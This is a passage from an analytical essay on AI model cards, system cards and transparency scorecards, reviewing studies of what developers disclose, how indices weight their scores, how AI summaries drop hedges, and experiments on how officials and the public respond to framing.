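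The limitations sections raise a similar problem, because a disclaimer counts as much as an error rate. Among the 100 most downloaded models, 89.2% of these sections contained a disclaimer, such as a warning not to use the model as a diagnostic tool, while 54% discussed limits of the model itself. Disclaimers can prevent misuse, but they also protect the developer if something goes wrong.

Inconsistent section names make keyword searches harder still. Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, found 947 different section names in a later sample of 100 Hugging Face cards and the documents for five leading models. Information about how to use a model appeared under 97 of them. Someone comparing two cards could easily conclude that one omits a subject when it covers that subject under an unexpected heading.

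### Why some topics disappear

Reuel and colleagues covered better-known developers and more recent models. Developers' own reports averaged 0.77 out of 3 for detail on social impacts, while evaluations by outsiders averaged 2.64. This comparison is too harsh on developers because the researchers found outside studies by searching for each topic. An outside paper on bias was included because it had evaluated bias, so it could hardly score zero, while a developer's report was included whether or not it mentioned bias.

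The changes over time are more convincing because they come from comparing developers' reports with one another. Reporting on environmental impact averaged 2.25 for the four models released in the third quarter of 2022 and 0.18 for the eleven released in the third quarter of 2025. Meta used to report on bias in detail, but it mentioned such evaluations only vaguely in its most recent release in the sample. Companies had published this information before, so a lack of know-how alone can't explain why they later left it out.

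Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people who worked for model developers, which gives their study evidence of motive that counts usually lack. One interviewee at a for-profit company called the environment "a touchy subject" and said that companies worried about looking bad "just don't report anything." Another said that in the current political climate, bias was "something we downplay." A third thought there were no good tests for bias, and others complained that nobody had the time or staff to design new ones.

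Ten anonymous interviews can't establish how common each motive is, but they are better evidence than any fill rate that some omissions favour the developer. They also suggest that critics should treat omissions about environmental impact differently from omissions about bias. A company knows roughly how much electricity it bought, so leaving that out is more suspicious than leaving out a harm that is hard to measure.

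### The transparency index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index gives a company one point for each of 100 pieces of information it discloses about how it built its main model, what the model can do, and how people use it. The average score was 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024, then fell to 41 in the December 2025 edition.

Some companies did become more secretive. In 2024, AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed the computing power and energy it had used for training, but in 2025 it did not. But Wan and colleagues had also changed the test. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same, 55 were new, and several became stricter. A company that used to earn a point for loosely describing its model's abilities now had to list the abilities it had specifically trained for.

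The list of companies changed too. Four of the 13 were new to the index, and they scored 32, 26, 14 and 14. Without them the 2025 average would have been 49, so their addition explains about half of the 17-point fall. The fall in the average is therefore a poor measure of how companies' transparency changed.

Scores also depend on how much effort a company puts into the index. According to *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), on the website of Stanford CRFM, the research centre behind the project, 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report in 2025, down from 74% the year before. Companies that saw their draft scores could reply with corrections and new disclosures, which raised the average by almost ten points, about a quarter of the final average. The public benefits from these extra disclosures, but they make it harder to track changes in transparency over time.

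Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models could do. Only four tested for risks before release and published the results with the model, and only three reported how well their safeguards worked. Wan and colleagues point out that capability scores help to sell a model, whereas reports about risk can lead to lawsuits. This gap is better evidence than a low total that the selection favours developers, because a company that was too busy to write documentation would presumably neglect capabilities and risks alike.

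### Longer cards, few shared tests

Free Systems began its trading card project by counting the words in 22 model and system cards, and found about 476,000 (*Model cards...collect ‘em all?*, Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026). The system cards averaged about 30,700 words, roughly 160 times the length of the average card on Hugging Face in 2022. At 250 words a minute, an average system card takes about two hours to read, and the whole collection takes about 32 hours.

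A legislator who spent those 32 hours might still be unable to say which model was safest. Companies often run different tests, and when they run the same one, they may give the model different tools, more time to reason or only some of the tasks. Campsie and colleagues concluded that two launches can each come with long tables of results but share "relatively little clean, head-to-head evidence." They add that a test made for one company's model isn't necessarily bad, because older tests often stop distinguishing between strong models.

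It is hard to judge from a word count whether a long document informs readers or hides information from them. Some of the best disclosures are long. A table of error rates by age, race and sex takes up more space than a single accuracy figure, and OpenAI's classifier for abuse images showed why the longer version matters. But a developer can also meet a demand for openness with so much text that few people will find the awkward part.

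The transparency index provides some unplanned evidence on this. Six companies had not submitted reports, so the researchers searched those companies' public documents and had an AI agent do the same. On average, the agent found relevant information that the researchers had missed on 13 of the 100 indicators, and missed information that they had found on eight. The researchers were specialists with a list of exactly what to look for, so an overseer without such a list would probably miss more.

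The agent's advantage was largest where the information was scattered across many pages. People did better on subjects such as training data, which required a close reading of a few documents. Readers may therefore miss more when information is scattered than when a document is long, and one long, searchable card may serve them better than a dozen short web pages.

Length doesn't guarantee detail either. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that system cards frequently mention outside evaluators in general terms but say little about what they did. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that outside evaluators publish detailed reports at least every quarter. It prioritizes clear commitments about what companies will disclose and a guarantee that developers can't block the findings. It concedes that detailed reports take more work and may expose security weaknesses, which could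 discourage companies from taking part. A short set of required disclosures in every card would probably help readers more than extra pages.

### Scorecards as dashboards

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, gathers evidence on 37 indicators in six domains, and seven outside experts then assign the grades. In July 2026 Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. Meta got a D+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

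An outside scorecard resembles a counter-map because critics use it to contest the companies' own picture. The Future of Life Institute says it wants to create "reputational pressure". That is a legitimate aim, but making a scorecard still involves selecting, classifying and ranking. One indicator rewards companies for answering the institute's own survey, and another rewards them for endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. A company could decline both and still run a careful safety programme.

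The weighting of the domains matters more. Each counts for a sixth of the overall grade, whether it has four indicators or ten. No company scored above a D+ in "existential safety", the domain that covers preparation for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. The institute says it highlights this subject because planning for existential risk has become a pressing need. Without that domain, Anthropic's overall grade would rise from a C+ to a B−. Someone who thinks existential risk matters most would want the domain to count for far more than a sixth.

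An invented example shows how much can depend on weights. Company A scores 90 out of 100 for documentation and 40 for safeguards, and company B scores 60 and 70:

| Weight on documentation | Company A | Company B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 60 | 66 | B |
| 50% | 65 | 65 | Tie |
| 60% | 70 | 64 | A |

If *w* is the weight on documentation, A scores 40 + 50*w* and B scores 70 − 10*w*, so A leads whenever *w* is above one half. Changing the weight can therefore reverse the order even if neither company changes anything. Adding the scores is also a choice, since it lets good documentation make up for weak safeguards. A scorer who objected to that could grade each company by its lower score, and B would then lead by 60 to 40.

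Almost any weighting of the index's six domains would keep Anthropic first, because it leads in five and gets the same letter grade as OpenAI in the sixth. The order lower down is less secure. Alibaba beats Meta on current harms, a domain that includes safety benchmarks, privacy and military use, but trails it overall. Going by the printed letters, the two would tie if current harms counted for about 40% of the total. Alibaba's letters are also at least as good as those of Z.ai, another Chinese developer, in every domain, yet Z.ai finishes ahead by 0.88 to 0.87 because the letters leave out fractions of a grade.

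In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov and colleagues had three language models vote on whether each subject was absent, mentioned or covered in detail. They gave 45% of the marks to safety evaluations and critical risks, and only 4% to risk mitigations, meaning what the developer did about the dangers. A developer could therefore score 96 out of 100 without describing any safeguards.

That scorecard put xAI in its top group, with about 80%. Wan and colleagues gave the same company 14 out of 100, tied for last place, and the Future of Life Institute ranked it seventh of nine. Timing may explain part of the difference, because Wan and colleagues assessed the older Grok 3 model. The subjects covered also matter, because the transparency index devotes 34 of its 100 points to data, computing power and other ingredients, about which xAI discloses almost nothing. But 80% is surprisingly high, given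 that Campsie and colleagues describe Grok 4.6, from August 2026, as the first Grok model with extensive documentation of this kind. An overseer who saw only one of these scorecards could conclude that xAI was among the most open companies or among the most closed, depending on which one it was.

Journalists then make a further selection. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) led with the finding that large companies had weakened earlier commitments, which the institute's own summary placed well below the rankings. The story also reported the main grades. Letter grades are easy to repeat because they need no explanation, so news stories tend to omit the weights behind them.

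### What a filled-in box proves

The makers of these scorecards are fairly frank about the scorecards' limits. The Future of Life Institute says it can't verify companies' claims and finds it hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice. A company with strong safeguards that it never describes may get the same grade as a company with none. Reuel and colleagues scored whether a report described an evaluation, not whether the evaluation was good, so a detailed account of a badly designed test could earn full marks.

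Automation makes this problem easier to overlook. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) describes a system that gathers published test results into a common format. An accurate entry passes the system's checks even if the developer left out the most important part. The paper also warns that the format reflects its designers' view of what a complete evaluation is. As with the EU code's four risks, a company can report the items the format lists and neglect everything else.

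Counts of public documents also miss what companies tell governments in private. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) observes that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly favour private disclosure. Scores based on public documents could then fall while some regulators learn more. Those regulators and the public would be judging the same model from different documents.

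Coders also read differently from overseers. They search for one item at a time until they find it or give up, so their scores show what an unusually patient reader could find in a document. A legislator's aide with twenty minutes may see a tenth of it, and which part they see depends on the order, the headings and the summary.

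## Experiments on how people read AI documents

Since at least 2022, researchers have given people model cards, risk reports and displays of model performance and recorded their responses. Most of these studies measured whether readers liked a document, found it easy to use or trusted the model it described, and a few also recorded readers' choices. A reader can like a document and still misjudge the model's risk, so good ratings are weak evidence that the document would help an overseer judge the model better.

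### Text, bars and a false label

The nearest AI equivalent of the Georgia map experiment is an investment game in *My Model is Unfair, Do People Even Care?* (Gaba, Kaufman and colleagues, 2023). In the game, 1,326 people in the United States each chose 48 times which of two machine-learning models should invest some money. One model treated men and women alike, while the other favoured one gender but earned more on average. In one round, the fair model returned 50% to everyone, and the biased one returned 40% to men and 80% to women, an average of 60%. Half of the participants saw the returns as text and half as bar charts.

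People who read the text chose the fair model 49.8% of the time, compared with 34.8% for those who saw charts. Both groups got the same figures, so this is equivalence framing. With about 660 people in each group, the gap is too large to be chance. Gaba and colleagues think written numbers make it easy to subtract, for example, 40 from 80, whereas a chart draws the eye to the tallest bar. The participants' explanations fit this, since those who saw charts more often said they had picked whichever model paid their own gender most.

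Self-interest mattered more than format. Among people investing for themselves, 59.0% chose the fair model when the biased one worked against their gender, but only 21.7% did when the biased one favoured it.

The format effect did not reappear in a second experiment, with 410 people, eight wordings of the text and four chart designs. People chose the fair model 42.7% of the time with charts and 41.0% with text. Gaba and colleagues call this reversal highly significant, but they ran the test on thousands of averages resampled from the same 410 people's answers, and enough resampling will make any gap look significant. With about 205 people in each group, a gap of under two points could easily be chance. They also warn against comparing the two experiments, because the second used only two levels of bias and the first used many. If that explains the difference, the effect of a chart depends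 on the figures in it, and designers can't assume that text will make readers care more about fairness.

A warning label had a larger effect. In the third experiment, 209 people chose models from bar charts, some of which carried the words "This robot is unfair to a specific gender". They chose the fair model 38.0% of the time without the warning, 54.2% when it correctly marked the biased model, and 25.4% when it falsely marked the fair one. Many participants followed the false warning even though the bars under it visibly contradicted it by showing equal returns for men and women.

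Overseers face a similar combination when a system card has a one-word verdict, such as "low" risk, above pages of results. The third experiment supports the claim that presentation can change decisions, in this case for the worse. But the participants received the same pay whatever they chose, and a regulator who has to defend a decision has more reason to check a label against the figures. The comparison of text and charts can't show which format led to better choices, because a person could reasonably prefer either fairness or a higher return.

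### Short cards and long reports

A team based mainly at Nokia Bell Labs tested whether people do better with a short card than with a full report (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025, *Impact Assessment Card*). The card used short phrases and grids to present an AI system's purpose, legal risk category, benefits, risks, safeguards and data, and the report covered the same content at greater length. The 235 participants were 65 developers, 65 compliance experts and 105 members of the public who roughly matched the US population by age, sex and race. The two systems were a supermarket checkout that recognises faces and a car park camera that reads number plates. Each participant used the card for one system and the report for the other, and wrote an email supporting or opposing each system after reading about it.

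| Average result (card / report) | Developers | Compliance experts | Members of the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usability, out of 100 | 67 / 59 | 69 / 58 | 63 / 49 |
| Quality of the email, out of 5 | 3.53 / 2.17 | 3.59 / 2.31 | 2.92 / 1.91 |
| Arguments in the email | 3.53 / 2.61 | 3.26 / 2.95 | 2.34 / 1.57 |
| Time taken | 6 min 5 s / 7 min 40 s | 7 min 24 s / 9 min 55 s | 5 min 26 s / 6 min 34 s |
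| Share who preferred the card | 58% | 58% | 70% |

The card did better than the report on every measure, and the experts' emails improved by at least as much as the public's. Two of the researchers graded the emails without knowing which document each writer had used, and gave high marks for a clear recommendation with varied arguments about risks, safeguards and benefits. The card sets these out side by side, so a writer could score well by turning its entries into sentences. The marks are good evidence that people found and used more of the information, but not that they judged the systems correctly, and emails for and against got almost identical marks on average.

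The study's five measures did not include whether the card made people more favourable to the systems, although every participant had to recommend or reject one. This is unfortunate because the card's designers displayed the benefits of AI prominently, believing that public discussion of the risks overshadowed them. Harley would have recognised this as selection with a purpose, and the emails could have shown whether it worked. The study's one hint is that the odds of preferring the card were about 40% lower among people who had rejected a system than among those who had recommended one. Perhaps sceptics wanted more detail to argue with. One developer found the card so simple that "there may be something missing in the big picture", a reasonable concern about any summary.

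Bogucka and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Vanessa Bracamonte and others that tested model cards on non-experts. Participants found a longer card harder to understand, but the shorter version made them think the AI was slightly less trustworthy.

Earlier interviews had shown that some readers can't get even the basics from a model card. In *Interactive Model Cards*, Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues (2022) showed a standard Hugging Face card to 20 analysts who used machine learning at work without formal training in it. The card described a model that labels text as positive or negative. Almost half the analysts could not say what the model did. Four took it for a general text classifier, and one thought the dataset was the model. Another analyst, explaining how quickly a card has to make clear what the model does, said "I would lose patience after 30-40 seconds".

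Crisan and colleagues then demonstrated a version with plainer language, warnings and a box for trying out sentences, and 18 of the 20 analysts found it easier to understand. Some of that gain probably came from the demonstration itself and from the analysts having already seen the standard card. The new features helped less with questions of ethics and safety. Only four analysts thought the ready-made examples of difficult cases could prompt a discussion, and two worried that more guidance would create a false sense of security.

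The researchers had also interviewed ten experts. One thought a model did well on a particular group of people, then made a more accurate judgement after noticing how few examples the group contained. The redesigned card warned readers about small groups.

### Reports that list more risks

Many model cards include too little about risk for their presentation to matter much. *RiskRAG* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) examined 450,000 Hugging Face cards from July 2024. Only 14% mentioned risks, and 96% of those repeated text from other cards. The paper's program, also called RiskRAG, drafts a fuller risk report. It finds the cards of similar models, adds harms from a database of real incidents, and uses a language model to adapt the results to the model in question. It then ranks the risks and pairs them with ways to reduce them.

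In a first study, 50 developers compared RiskRAG reports with the risk sections of ordinary model cards. On a five-point scale, they rated the RiskRAG reports higher for covering a wide range of risks (4.46 against 3.40) and for offering clear ways to reduce them (4.08 against 3.08). About three-quarters preferred the RiskRAG reports, but the developers did not find them significantly easier to understand or more relevant to their task.

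The second study came closer to a real decision. 38 developers, 40 designers and 37 media professionals chose between two models for a job such as subtitling broadcasts, first using short descriptions. They then read about a serious failure of a similar system, together with either the ordinary risk sections or the RiskRAG reports, and could change their choice. Everyone did this twice, once with each type of report.

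Developers and designers explained their choices better after reading RiskRAG's reports, but the effect on the choices themselves was slight. With RiskRAG, 82% of developers changed their minds, compared with 76% with ordinary cards. For designers, it was 70% compared with 62%. These differences amount to about two developers and three designers. Media professionals did not change their minds more often with RiskRAG. Most people changed their minds whichever report they read, perhaps because they had all just read about a failure.

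Developers and media professionals also became less confident in their choices after reading either type of report. Rao and colleagues say confidence fell further with RiskRAG and take this as a sign of more careful thought. But the difference in how far confidence fell was not statistically significant in any group.

The researchers deliberately picked pairs of models for which there was no right choice. This suited a study of how people reason, but nobody could tell whether the longer list of risks led to better choices. The list may also have been wrong in places. When Rao and colleagues compared RiskRAG's retrieved risks with those on popular models' own cards, the program found three-quarters of the developers' risks, but only a fifth of what it retrieved matched anything on the cards. Some of the extra entries were real risks that the developers had left out, and a later step removes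 irrelevant ones. Still, the 50 developers rated RiskRAG's information as more reliable without testing any of the models it described. Readers can trust a report that lists many plausible risks even if some of them don't apply to the model.

### Warnings and deserved trust

Chatbots usually carry a short warning that AI can make mistakes. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested whether more specific warnings change how much people trust language models for health information. They preregistered their hypotheses and randomly assigned 500 people to five groups. One group saw only a general disclaimer. The other four clicked through cards about either general or health-specific risks, with or without an explanation of how the models produce such errors. Everyone then looked at the same five sample conversations, about topics such as diabetes and loneliness,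 and answered questions about trust.

The cards reduced trust by 0.45 standard deviations. If trust scores follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of the people who saw cards trusted the models less than the average person in the disclaimer group did. The health-specific cards reduced trust more than the general ones. This is good evidence that a document can change beliefs, but participants had to spend at least five seconds on each card and rate its importance, and people who can skip a warning would probably react less.

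Zhou and colleagues also expected the cards to make people more confident in deciding when to rely on AI, but overall they did not. Confidence was higher with the cards among people who knew more about AI, and lower among those who were less inclined to analytical thinking. The cards also reduced trust more for some uses than for others. People still preferred language models to web search for emotional companionship, whatever they had read.

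A fall in trust is an improvement only for people who trusted the models too much. Suppose a chatbot gives bad advice in 10% of cases. Anna thinks the figure is 2% and Ben thinks it is 20%. A warning then raises both estimates by eight percentage points. Anna is now right, but Ben's estimate is 28%. Their average error is nine points both before and after the warning. A researcher who looked only at the average estimate would see a large effect and might call the warning a success.

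In the disclaimer group, people who understood language models less well trusted them more. The health warnings reduced trust most among such people, so they may have corrected some excess trust. But the researchers tested understanding with only two questions and did not measure how much trust the models deserved.

Other kinds of explanation increase trust. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) describes an experiment in which 128 people looked at charts that explained a model's behaviour, with or without a commentary by a language model. With the commentary, their average rating of their own understanding rose from 3.61 to 3.96 out of five, and their trust rose from 3.76 to 4.01. Because people were rating their own understanding, a fluent commentary could raise the scores even if it was wrong, so a developer that adds one to its dashboard shouldn't take higher ratings as proof that readers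 have learned something.

### Forty-two new model cards

All of these participants knew they were in a study. In November 2022, Liang and colleagues tested model cards in conditions closer to ordinary use. They picked 42 popular Hugging Face models that had no card, or one of at most 100 words, and added detailed cards averaging about 600 words. One of the researchers, who worked at Hugging Face, wrote them in about 40 minutes each. The team then compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after the change, using 92 similar models with unchanged cards to account for general changes in traffic.

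The researchers added the model cards in two batches. Downloads of the 26 models in the first batch rose by 2.2% (95% confidence interval −1.5% to 5.9%), while those of the comparison models rose by 2.4%. Downloads of the 16 models in the second batch, a week later, rose by 29.0% (10.6% to 47.5%), while those of the comparison models showed no significant change.

The Thanksgiving holiday can't easily explain why one batch rose and the other didn't, though Liang and colleagues suggest it may have hidden an effect in the first batch. Thanksgiving fell on 24 November that year, within three weeks of both uploads, and the comparison models went through the same holiday.

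The small number of models is a more likely reason. The interval for the second batch is about five times as wide as for the first, far more than the difference in batch size would explain, so its models must have varied a great deal. A few of them could account for most of the rise. How to combine the batches is also debatable. The average rise is about 12% if each of the 42 models counts equally, but only about 3% if each batch is weighted by the precision of its estimate. Neither figure adjusts for the comparison models.

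The test bears on the fourth claim because choosing a model is a real decision, but it compared a detailed card with almost no card rather than two ways of presenting the same facts. A new card might also increase downloads by making the model easier to find or explaining how to install it. More downloads aren't clearly a good result for an overseer, since a card that honestly described a serious flaw should put some users off.

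### Caveats in AI summaries

Someone who has to deal with a 200-page system card will be tempted to ask a chatbot for the main points. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original scientific texts. They looked for three ways in which a summary can make a conclusion broader. These invented sentences show what each would do to a system card:

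| Change | System card | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| A measured result becomes a general statement | "The model refused 97% of the harmful requests we tried." | "The model refuses harmful requests." |
| The past tense becomes the present | "Testers found no signs of sabotage." | "There are no signs of sabotage." |
| A finding becomes advice | "The safeguards stopped most attacks." | "Companies should adopt the model." |

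Three of the models, ChatGPT-4o, LLaMA 3.3 70B and DeepSeek, broadened conclusions in 26% to 73% of cases, depending on the model and the instructions. Asking for accuracy did not help. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion, compared with 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries after a simple request and 80 after a request to avoid inaccuracies. Claude models did best, and their summaries of abstracts were not significantly broader than the originals. Peters and Chin-Yee also compared AI summaries of medical articles with summaries by human experts, and found that the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the AI summaries. Their standard for broadening is strict, because a change of tense is enough to count and the broader statement may well be true.

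Companies have since replaced all of those models, but later studies have found related problems. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) examines whether models preserve an author's degree of certainty when they rewrite a text. In one example, a radiologist wrote that a feature on a scan was possibly due to a lung disease, and the model's paraphrase attributed it to the disease without qualification. Most of the models in the study tended to make claims sound more certain than they were in the original.

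The two studies differ on what helps. Peters and Chin-Yee recommend a low temperature, which makes a model's choice of words less random, because broad conclusions were much rarer at a temperature of zero. *From 'May' to 'Is'* reports that always choosing the most likely next word, which is in effect what a temperature of zero does, made the distortion of certainty worse. It also found that better instructions helped somewhat, whereas asking for accuracy had backfired in Peters and Chin-Yee's earlier study. The studies used different models and measured different things, since a claim can be narrow and still too certain. An overseer can't rely on either remedy without testing it on the documents in question.

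Many people will read a summary of a summary, for instance when a chatbot condenses a news story about a system card. If each rewriting removed 30% of the hedges, three rewritings would leave about a third of them (0.7³ ≈ 0.34). *From 'May' to 'Is'* found that distortions built up over successive rewritings of medical texts, while most of the damage to scientific texts happened in the first rewriting. Some hedges may disappear before publication, now that researchers use language models to write. *SciZoom* (2026) reports that words such as "may" and "possibly" became 22.8% rarer in machine-learning abstracts after such models came into use, though changing fashions in writing could have contributed.

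Missing facts are harder to notice than missing hedges. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, point out that an omission leaves nothing in the summary to inspect, so every sentence can be correct while the reader still misses a crucial condition. Harley's silences, the things maps leave out, pose the same difficulty, but a summary can be compared with its original. *OmitEHR* (2026) describes such a comparison for 25 AI-written summaries of hospital stays. A program listed the ten most likely omissions from each summary, and two doctors reviewed the lists independently. For 24 of the 25 summaries, the doctors agreed on at least one omission that mattered.

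The doctors often disagreed about what mattered. At least one doctor considered 141 of the program's 250 candidates important, but both agreed on only 71. A second method, which used a language model as the judge, found an omission that both doctors confirmed in only 12 of the 25 summaries. Asking another chatbot to check the first one's summary is therefore better than not checking, but it is likely to miss a lot.

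AI models can give incomplete answers even when asked directly about weaknesses. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), experts assessed AI answers about scientific papers. When asked for a method's main limitations, one answer left out the limitation behind all the method's other computational problems. People still seem to write better summaries than AI models, at least for now. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) compared five leading models with human writers and found that the human advantage grew when the comparison used newly written summaries that the models were unlikely to have seen in training.

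None of these studies used system cards. They are good evidence that AI summaries further filter what a developer has chosen to report, but they don't show that this filtering favours the developer. If a developer writes in a card that a model "may" help someone make a weapon, a summary that drops the "may" exaggerates the danger. A summary can just as easily drop the hedge from a reassuring finding, which understates the danger.

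The way an overseer words a question may also affect a chatbot's answer. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Jackson and others, in which language models were less likely to explain probabilities when a scenario was more severe or the user's wording was anxious. Both conditions would apply if a worried legislator asked a chatbot about the chance of a catastrophe.

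## Experiments with legislators and public officials

Most participants in the experiments so far were members of the public, students or developers. Legislators and officials might be harder to influence, because they read reports for a living, know their subjects and have heard most kinds of advocacy before. But they have voters to please and past positions to defend, which could make them worse judges of unwelcome evidence. Several teams have tested this by giving politicians different versions of the same problem, and some teams gave the public the same task for comparison.

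### Gains and losses

The cleanest test uses a problem that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981. A disease will kill 600 people unless the government acts. One programme would save 200 of them for certain. The other has a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Some participants read the problem in those words. Others read that 400 people will die under the first programme, while the second has a one-in-three chance that nobody dies and a two-in-three chance that all 600 do. Both versions describe the same two programmes, so this is equivalence framing.

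Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2017), in *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, gave the problem to 154 members of parliament in Belgium, Canada and Israel, and to 1,557 citizens of the same countries. The study's supplement, *Supporting Materials for “Non-Representative Representatives”*, gives the estimated share who chose the gamble:

| | Lives saved | Deaths | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All politicians | 41% | 80% | 39 points |
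| All citizens | 36% | 71% | 35 points |
| Belgian politicians / citizens | 41% / 32% | 83% / 74% | 42 / 42 points |
| Canadian politicians / citizens | 34% / 37% | 79% / 72% | 45 / 35 points |
| Israeli politicians / citizens | 53% / 39% | 69% / 66% | 16 / 27 points |

Politicians were about as sensitive to the wording as everyone else. The Israeli politicians look less sensitive, but there were only 29 of them. The results changed little when politicians were compared with citizens of similar age and sex. Pacific Standard's *Politicians Really Aren’t Better Decision Makers* (2014), which covered an early version of the study, quoted the researchers' conclusion that politicians "remain just as human as those who elect them".

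In a later round, 377 politicians chose between two economic plans, one with 3% growth and a 3% deficit and the other with 5% growth and a 5% deficit. The researchers varied which plan they described as the current policy. When it was the 3% plan, 69% of politicians chose that plan, compared with 34% when it was the 5% plan. Calling the 3% plan the current policy therefore raised its support by 35 points among politicians. The increase among citizens was 28 points. Some of this preference is sensible because changing a policy has costs, but that doesn't explain why the label on a hypothetical plan influenced politicians more than citizens.

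Sheffer and colleagues also report that politicians were more willing than citizens to put money into a struggling programme. In the scenario participants read, a government had lent $500 million to small businesses, had got back less than it expected, and had to decide whether to invest another $100 million. The politicians voted to continue in 84% of cases and the citizens in 71%. The researchers treat this as a sign of the sunk-cost fallacy. However, participants also read that officials expected to recover both the extra $100 million and the earlier shortfall. Anyone who believed that forecast had a good reason to vote yes, so the result may show only that politicians trust official forecasts more than citizens do.

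### A map beside two stories

In the disease problem, everyone gets the same facts, but advocates usually add facts as well as choosing words. In *How Narrative Focus and a Statistical Map Shape Health Policy Support*, Niederdeppe, Roh and Dreisbach (2015) tested how American state legislators respond to a map beside a story. The subject was food deserts, poor neighbourhoods without a supermarket nearby. They emailed 7,331 legislators in 2012, and 496 completed the study. Democrats made up 60% of these participants but only 43% of all state legislators.

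One group answered the questions without reading anything. The other four read a story about childhood obesity in Philadelphia that recommended three policies. One version followed Jason Footes, a real young person from the city who was trying to lose weight. The other described the same difficulties among the city's children in general. Half of the readers of each version also saw a government map of food deserts across the United States. All the readers then wrote down up to three thoughts they had had while reading and rated the policies from 1 (strongly oppose) to 5 (strongly support).

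| Average | Jason's story | Jason's story and map | Community story | Community story and map | No message |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thoughts that argued against the story | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.22 | – |
| Thoughts only about social causes or solutions | 0.91 | 1.33 | 1.27 | 1.25 | – |
| Support for grants to shops that sell healthy food | 3.10 | 3.35 | 3.61 | 3.34 | 3.24 |
| Support for incentives to open supermarkets | 3.58 | 3.72 | 3.94 | 3.66 | 3.59 |
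| Support for farmers' markets | 3.97 | 3.98 | 4.13 | 4.09 | 3.96 |

Adding the map to Jason's story halved the number of counterarguments legislators raised, probably because a reader who sees food deserts all over the country can't easily dismiss one boy as a special case. It also increased their thoughts about social causes. Thoughts that combined social causes with personal choices fell from 1.13 to 0.73 per person, although the article's text describes this change as an increase. The map therefore moved legislators closer to the advocates' message, but not towards a more complicated view of obesity. The map hardly changed their thoughts when it accompanied the community story.

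The effects on policy support are less certain. The map raised support for the shop grants by 0.25 points beside Jason's story and lowered it by 0.27 beside the community story. The difference between these effects was statistically significant (p = 0.04), and a similar difference for supermarkets narrowly missed significance (p = 0.07). For both policies, the map lowered support beside the community story by at least as much as it raised support beside Jason's. Niederdeppe and colleagues' conclusion that the map mattered only with the individual story is therefore right for the thoughts but doesn't match this pattern in policy support. It isn't obvious why a map of a national problem would make a story about a whole community less persuasive, and the drop may be due to chance.

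None of the four messages produced significantly more support than no message, but the study could easily have missed a modest effect. With about 93 legislators in each group that read a story, two groups had to differ by roughly a third of a point in their support for the shop grants for the difference to be significant. In standard deviations, that is nearly three times the effect that Georgia's COVID maps had on residents' views about reopening. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a map can change how legislators argue with a story, but weak evidence about whether it can change their votes.

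### A story that backfired

Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues later tested stories without a map in a larger study, *When “Tried and True” Advocacy Strategies Backfire* (2021). They analysed answers from 623 state and territorial legislators in late 2019. One group read a plain argument for public spending on childcare. Another read the same argument inside a story about Alisha and Jason, a Denver couple who could not find affordable care for their two children. A third read the argument and a shorter version of the story, and a fourth read nothing.

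On a seven-point scale, the full story lowered support for the policies by 0.27 points compared with no message, which could be chance (p = 0.21). Legislators' stated likelihood of acting, for example by discussing the policies with colleagues or asking staff for a briefing, fell by 0.36 points (p = 0.044). Their agreement with arguments against the policies, such as that parents should stay at home with young children, rose by 0.42 points (p = 0.022). The plain argument had almost no effect on support.

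Each of these results is fairly weak, and the researchers tested many outcomes. They also removed people who spent under 20 seconds on a message, which may have made the comparison with the fourth group slightly uneven because that group had no message to read. Still, the story did worse on all four main measures, although the researchers had expected it to help.

Winett and colleagues had tested the same messages that autumn on the general public, where the story increased support. Legislators may distrust such stories because they use them themselves. Many had also debated childcare already, and party mattered far more than any message, with Republicans almost three points less supportive than Democrats. About a third of the legislators sat on a health committee and a third on an education committee, but the researchers found no sign that committee members reacted differently from other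 legislators. Committee membership is only a rough measure of expertise, but if knowing the subject made legislators less sensitive to presentation, committee members would probably have reacted somewhat differently.

A legislator who resists a moving story may be a good judge of evidence, or may ignore sound evidence too. This experiment can't distinguish between the two, because nobody could say how much a reasonable person should have changed their mind about childcare.

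### Who sends the message

Pereira, Giger and colleagues (2024), in *Encouraging politicians to act on climate*, observed politicians who didn't know they were being studied, which a survey can't do. They worked with Oxford Net Zero, a university climate programme that was inviting local politicians to an online seminar in 2021. The programme emailed invitations to 21,932 addresses in the United States and five European countries. Recipients opened 5,298 of the invitations, and the researchers recorded whether they clicked on the links.

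Some invitations came from a climate scientist and others from a local councillor. European politicians were 2.3 percentage points more likely to click when the scientist wrote (p = 0.03), although the researchers had expected politicians to respond better to a fellow politician. American officials were 4.2 points less likely to click when the scientist wrote, which could be due to chance. Among Republicans the drop was 14.7 points (p = 0.04), but this result comes from an exploratory analysis. The scientist was based in Britain, and Republicans may have disliked hearing from a foreign expert in particular.

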